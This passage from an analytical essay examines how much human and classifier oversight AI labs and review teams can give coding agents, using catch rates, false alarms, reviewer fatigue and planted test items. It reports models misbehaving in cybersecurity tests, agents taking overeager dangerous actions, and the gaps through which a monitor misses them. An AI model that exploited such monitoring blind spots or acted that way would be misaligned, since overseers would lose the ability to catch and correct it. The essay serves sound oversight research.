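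In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Early review may help most with such a model, but Transluce can't publish those results. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

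In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

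Assessors also save reading time by talking to staff. An engineer who remembers a strange result can direct an assessor to it in five minutes, while finding it in the records might take weeks. But engineers' time is scarce too. For one earlier review, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about its report, which the company's staff had to answer.

### How fast models arrive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Opus 5 on 24 July. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation of Opus 5.5 to 22 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those two models on 9 November. If Opus 5.5 came out around the date of METR's report, these releases were 38 days apart on average.

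Six people who read carefully for six hours a day have 180 hours a week together, less than half the 424 hours of text that one Anthropic engineer's agents write in the same week. If the six did nothing else for 38 days, they would have about 980 hours, enough to study a few questions closely. But they also have to run experiments, interview staff, write reports and negotiate redactions.

Examining even part of a company's defences can take weeks. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's April risk report also relied on red-teaming of the company's monitoring. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that the red-teaming had covered one key component, not the whole system.

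Reviews can also appear after a lab has released newer models than the ones they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. Anthropic released Opus 5, the 5.1 models and Opus 5.5 in the 16 weeks between those dates, and version 5.2 four days after the review.

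A late review can still improve the next risk report, but it can't influence a past release. METR has partly moved away from testing models one at a time. Its public list has nine model evaluations dated 2025 and two dated 2026, although it also did some testing for Anthropic's system cards. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. This approach covers each company's monitoring and procedures, which change less often than its models, so the findings may stay useful for longer.

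### Sensible priorities or too little time

Concentrating experts on the most capable models and the most severe dangers makes sense. A virologist who spends a week on a model no more dangerous than its predecessor has less time for one that might be. Swedish breast screening rationed second readers in a similar way and still found more cancers. On this view, the system was working as intended when Opus 5 had no uplift trials.

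The same pattern could also arise because releases come too quickly for a fuller review. A lab with 38 days between models will naturally prefer tests that finish overnight, and may come to see slower ones as unnecessary. The system cards don't show which explanation is right, since a lab could describe a skipped trial in the same words whether it thought the trial would add nothing or lacked the time to run it.

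Anthropic rated alignment risk as very low in its July card for Opus 5. By 1 September it had raised the rating to low because of newly disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. More expert time before release might not have revealed these incidents, but the revision gives some reason for concern because it shows how uncertain the earlier rating was.

Labs have no equivalent of a cancer registry to show what their screening tests missed. They could partly make up for this by giving full expert review to a few randomly chosen models that those tests had cleared. If the experts never changed the verdict, the case for skipping their review would be much stronger. If labs also published the hours and days spent on each review, readers could see whether experts get more time for more dangerous models or only when the schedule allows.

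In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

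Six weeks is worth more to reviewers than that estimate suggests. It gives a team of six about 1,080 hours, slightly more than the average gap between releases did. The team gains this time only if Anthropic uses the pause for review and doesn't later shorten the tests to make up for the delay.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This would give the six about 360 hours to examine each model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

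## A worked budget for one review team

METR's staff have weeks to examine a model, but a team that oversees agents in daily use gets a new queue of actions every morning. In the example below, the team faces 10,000 agent actions a day, of which 20, or 0.2 percent, are dangerous. It has three reviewers who can each read carefully for five hours a day, so its daily attention budget is 900 minutes.

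### Reading at random or letting a classifier choose

At two minutes per action, the team can read 450 of the day's 10,000 actions. If it picks them at random, it will read 0.9 of the day's 20 dangerous actions on average. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, the team stops about 0.12 dangerous actions a day, or one every eight days, while the agents take about 160 in the same period. Reviewers who caught every dangerous action they read would still stop only 0.9 a day on average, because nobody reads the other 9,550 actions.

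A classifier can read all of them. With the 89 percent catch rate and 0.4 percent false alarm rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode, the number of flagged actions is

0.89 × 20 + 0.004 × 9,980 = 17.8 + 39.9 ≈ 58

The team can spend ten minutes on each flagged action and still have time for about 160 two-minute audits of unflagged actions. Nearly one in three flagged actions is dangerous, compared with one in 500 in a random sample.

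However, if the classifier holds every flagged action until a person decides, the reviewers can't stop any more dangerous actions than the classifier already has. They can only release some of the 58 it holds. This helps with the 40 acceptable ones, but a reviewer who catches 80 percent of dangerous actions would also release three or four of the 18 dangerous ones, and reviewers as careless as Anthropic's testers would release about 15. Releasing a held action should therefore require more than a click. The team could also leave every block in place and let the agent look for another route, which would free enough time for 450 audits a day but leave some legitimate work undone.

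### Looking for what the classifier missed

About two dangerous actions a day go unflagged, or 2.2 in every 10,000. The chance that *n* random audits include none of them is (1 − 0.00022)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 13,600, so at 160 audits a day, the team needs 85 days for a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one. The classifier misses nearly 190 dangerous actions in that time.

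The reviewer also has to recognise the dangerous action. If reviewers recognise 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions they audit, a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 100,000 audits, or 625 days.

Audits on this scale can't measure the classifier's accuracy either. Over 85 days, the sample would contain about three dangerous actions if the classifier catches 89 percent and about six if it catches 78 percent. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, even if the reviewers recognised every one.

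### Other rates

The first two rates come from the study of paid testers, and the 0.4 percent rate comes from Anthropic employees' ordinary work several months earlier. Nobody has published all three rates for the same stream of actions, so other values are worth trying.

In March, Anthropic found that the classifier caught 83 percent of the real overeager actions in a small set. Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not check some file edits.

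| Change to the example | Flagged per day | Minutes at ten each | Audits per day | Dangerous but unflagged | Days for a 95% chance of sampling one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 577 | 160 | 2.2 | 85 |
| Catch rate of 83% | 57 | 565 | 167 | 3.4 | About 50 |
| Catch rate of 93% | 59 | 585 | 157 | 1.4 | About 135 |
| Auto mode's first check alone (93.4% caught, 8.5% false alarms) | 867 | 8,670 | 0 | 1.3 | – |
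| Two dangerous actions a day | 42 | 418 | 241 | 0.2 | About 560 |

The false alarm rate affects the workload most. If it exceeds about 0.7 percent, reviewing flagged actions takes all 900 minutes and leaves no time for audits. A higher catch rate barely changes the workload, but it makes the remaining misses harder to find.

In the last row, the agent is ten times safer, but reviewers still spend about seven hours a day on flagged actions because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The team would need well over a year of audits to have a good chance of sampling one miss.

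### A reviewer who tires

The calculation so far gives reviewers the same catch rate all day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of actions reviewed:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20 percent, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60 percent at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th.

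Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated reviewer saw only the actions that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions through without review, but lowering it tires the reviewer with safe ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
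|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is worse than escalating 64 to 72 percent. The percentages don't carry over to the example, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. Even those labels are debatable, because when Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, the "cautious" one called 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. The example's 20 dangerous actions a day would also depend on who counted them.

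More importantly, this is a simulation, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their later decline fits Turan's idea, but a reviewer who never does better than 17 percent lets at least 83 percent of dangerous actions through at any escalation rate. Besides a shorter queue, reviewers like these need conditions in which they would catch even the first dangerous action of the day, such as more time and a clear account of what the action does.

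Under this model, the team could review flagged actions more reliably in the same amount of time by doing them before the audits. Each of the three reviewers handles about 19 flagged actions and 54 audits a day. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who starts with the flagged actions handles all of them at full reliability, while one who mixes them with the audits averages about 69 percent reliability on them. The exact figures are doubtful, but the flagged actions should still come first if attention declines at all during the day.

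### Two systems that look equally good

How much review a system needs depends partly on whether its mistakes are easy to pick out. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. One asked whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a person, so the reliability of the whole arrangement was

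share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the arrangement was at least 76 percent reliable required human review of 39.2 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5. At ten minutes per review, the difference is 96 minutes of reviewer time per 100 cases.

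Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet 5 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. Neither is far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

But comparisons at a single target can mislead. Some systems use only a few confidence levels, so a slightly stricter threshold can send many more cases to reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels across all its development cases, and the only workable threshold sent every case to reviewers.

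Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of cases right, rather than having anyone review them, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90 percent. When they assumed 80 percent instead, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53 to 76 percent. Better ranking also makes it possible to meet a target with less accurate reviewers. Sonnet 5's threshold would still meet the 76 percent target if reviewers were right 68 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right 81 percent of the time.

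### Paying people to look

Even a reviewer with enough time to read carefully may not do so. Knowledge at Wharton describes a problem that the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which vigilance costs employers more as AI makes fewer mistakes. An employer can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it rewards correct results. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything earns nearly as much as a careful one.

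A reviewer who would otherwise approve everything unread might value the two minutes that careful reading takes at $2. In the example, 0.2 percent of actions are dangerous. If careful reading catches 80 percent of those, it changes the result for 0.16 percent of randomly chosen actions. A bonus for each correct decision would have to be $1,250 to make the reading worthwhile, and the employer would pay it for almost every action, since almost every approval is correct. If 2 percent of actions were dangerous, a $125 bonus would be enough.

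Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that any payment that depends only on accuracy, however elaborate, has to grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, though it may grow more slowly than in this example. Their solution is to plant tasks in which the AI's output is known to be wrong and pay a bonus for catching those errors. If one action in 20 is planted, careful reading earns the bonus on 4 percent of actions. A $50 bonus is then enough, at an average cost of $2 per action, however rarely the agent makes a real mistake.

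The proof assumes that reviewers weigh only money against effort and that the employer can't fine them. Professional pride or fear of losing the job could keep some people careful for less pay. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated workers, so it is unclear how well it would work on real ones. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact sums, and it gives employers a reason to keep a less reliable AI or drop human review. Bastani and Cachon's work is also a reason to prefer AI that fails in predictable places, because people can then concentrate on those.

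### What each remedy costs

The team has five main ways to get more out of its 900 minutes. The table gives one version of each.

| Remedy | Example | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer escalations | Halve the false alarm rate to 0.2% | Saves 200 minutes a day |
| Better ranking | Label 750 past actions, at ten minutes each, to set the threshold | Costs 7,500 minutes once |
| Planted test items | Add eight to the daily audits | Costs 16 minutes a day |
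| Shorter shifts | Rest for ten minutes in every hour | Costs 150 minutes a day |
| Independent first judgments | Have a second person judge each flagged action separately | Costs 577 minutes a day |

The strongest evidence for escalating less comes from auto mode's second check. In the example, it removes about 808 false alarms a day, which would take nine times the team's budget to review. Based on Anthropic's March figures, it also lets about two more dangerous actions through each day. The team has to accept missing some dangerous actions because it can't read 867 actions carefully.

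Like READY, the large Swedish MASAI trial supports better ranking. It used risk scores to cut radiologists' readings by 44 percent and still found more cancers. Ranking may also weaken the prevalence effect, because nearly a third of the flagged actions are dangerous. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. The main drawback is the time needed to label past cases, which would take the whole team more than eight days and might need repeating when the agent changes.

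Airport screening systems already routinely insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener immediately when a detected threat was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. In its experiments, scattering such tests through a search task helped people detect rare targets. But people may learn to recognize the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

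Yin and colleagues suggest either inserting an error into AI output or reusing a real mistake that somebody corrected earlier. Real mistakes look more natural, but a team needs a stock of them. Planted actions must never run, even if the reviewer approves them.

With eight planted actions a day, the team would have 60 results within eight working days. If reviewers catch about 80 percent, that is enough to estimate their catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The team can also test the classifier on planted actions, which takes no review time once somebody has written the actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers go further and report how often their oversight catches an AI system instructed to sabotage research. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate because the test needs a realistic copy of the developer's working environment.

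The evidence for shorter shifts is mixed. Mackworth's clock watchers got worse within an hour, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers mostly improved during a session. The study notes that mammograms are more varied than a radar screen and stay visible until the reader has finished, and that readers are motivated by wanting to reduce illness. An agent's held actions also wait for the reviewer, so the team may tire more slowly than Mackworth's men. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds the research on how long people can work without a break contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ so much. The team should therefore measure its own catch rate by hour before giving up 150 minutes a day.

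Having reviewers judge each action independently first addresses their deference to the classifier, which more rest would not do. Wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, so a reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict first may repeat it. A second reader for every flagged action would exceed the budget. Asking the reviewer to write down a verdict before seeing the classifier's reasons might add a minute per action, or 58 minutes a day, but the reviewer would still know that the classifier had flagged the action. The team could hide the flags by mixing the flagged actions with the 160 audits. Each action would then get about four minutes, and the share of dangerous actions in the queue would fall from 31 to 8 percent.

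Working without the AI may also preserve skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. In this model, the better the AI is, the more cases people must do themselves to keep their skill. For radiologists, the share is more than nine in ten, which would eliminate most of the time AI saves. But that figure is a calculation rather than a measurement, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no loss of skill after a period with AI.

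The team doesn't have time for all of these at once. If it keeps spending ten minutes on each flagged action and adds the rest breaks and planted items, it has 157 minutes left for ordinary audits, enough for 78 a day. It would then need 174 days instead of 85 to have a 95 percent chance of sampling one missed dangerous action. Planted items are the sensible place to start, because they take only 16 minutes a day and the team can use them to test whether rest breaks or independent judgments raise the catch rate enough to justify the time.
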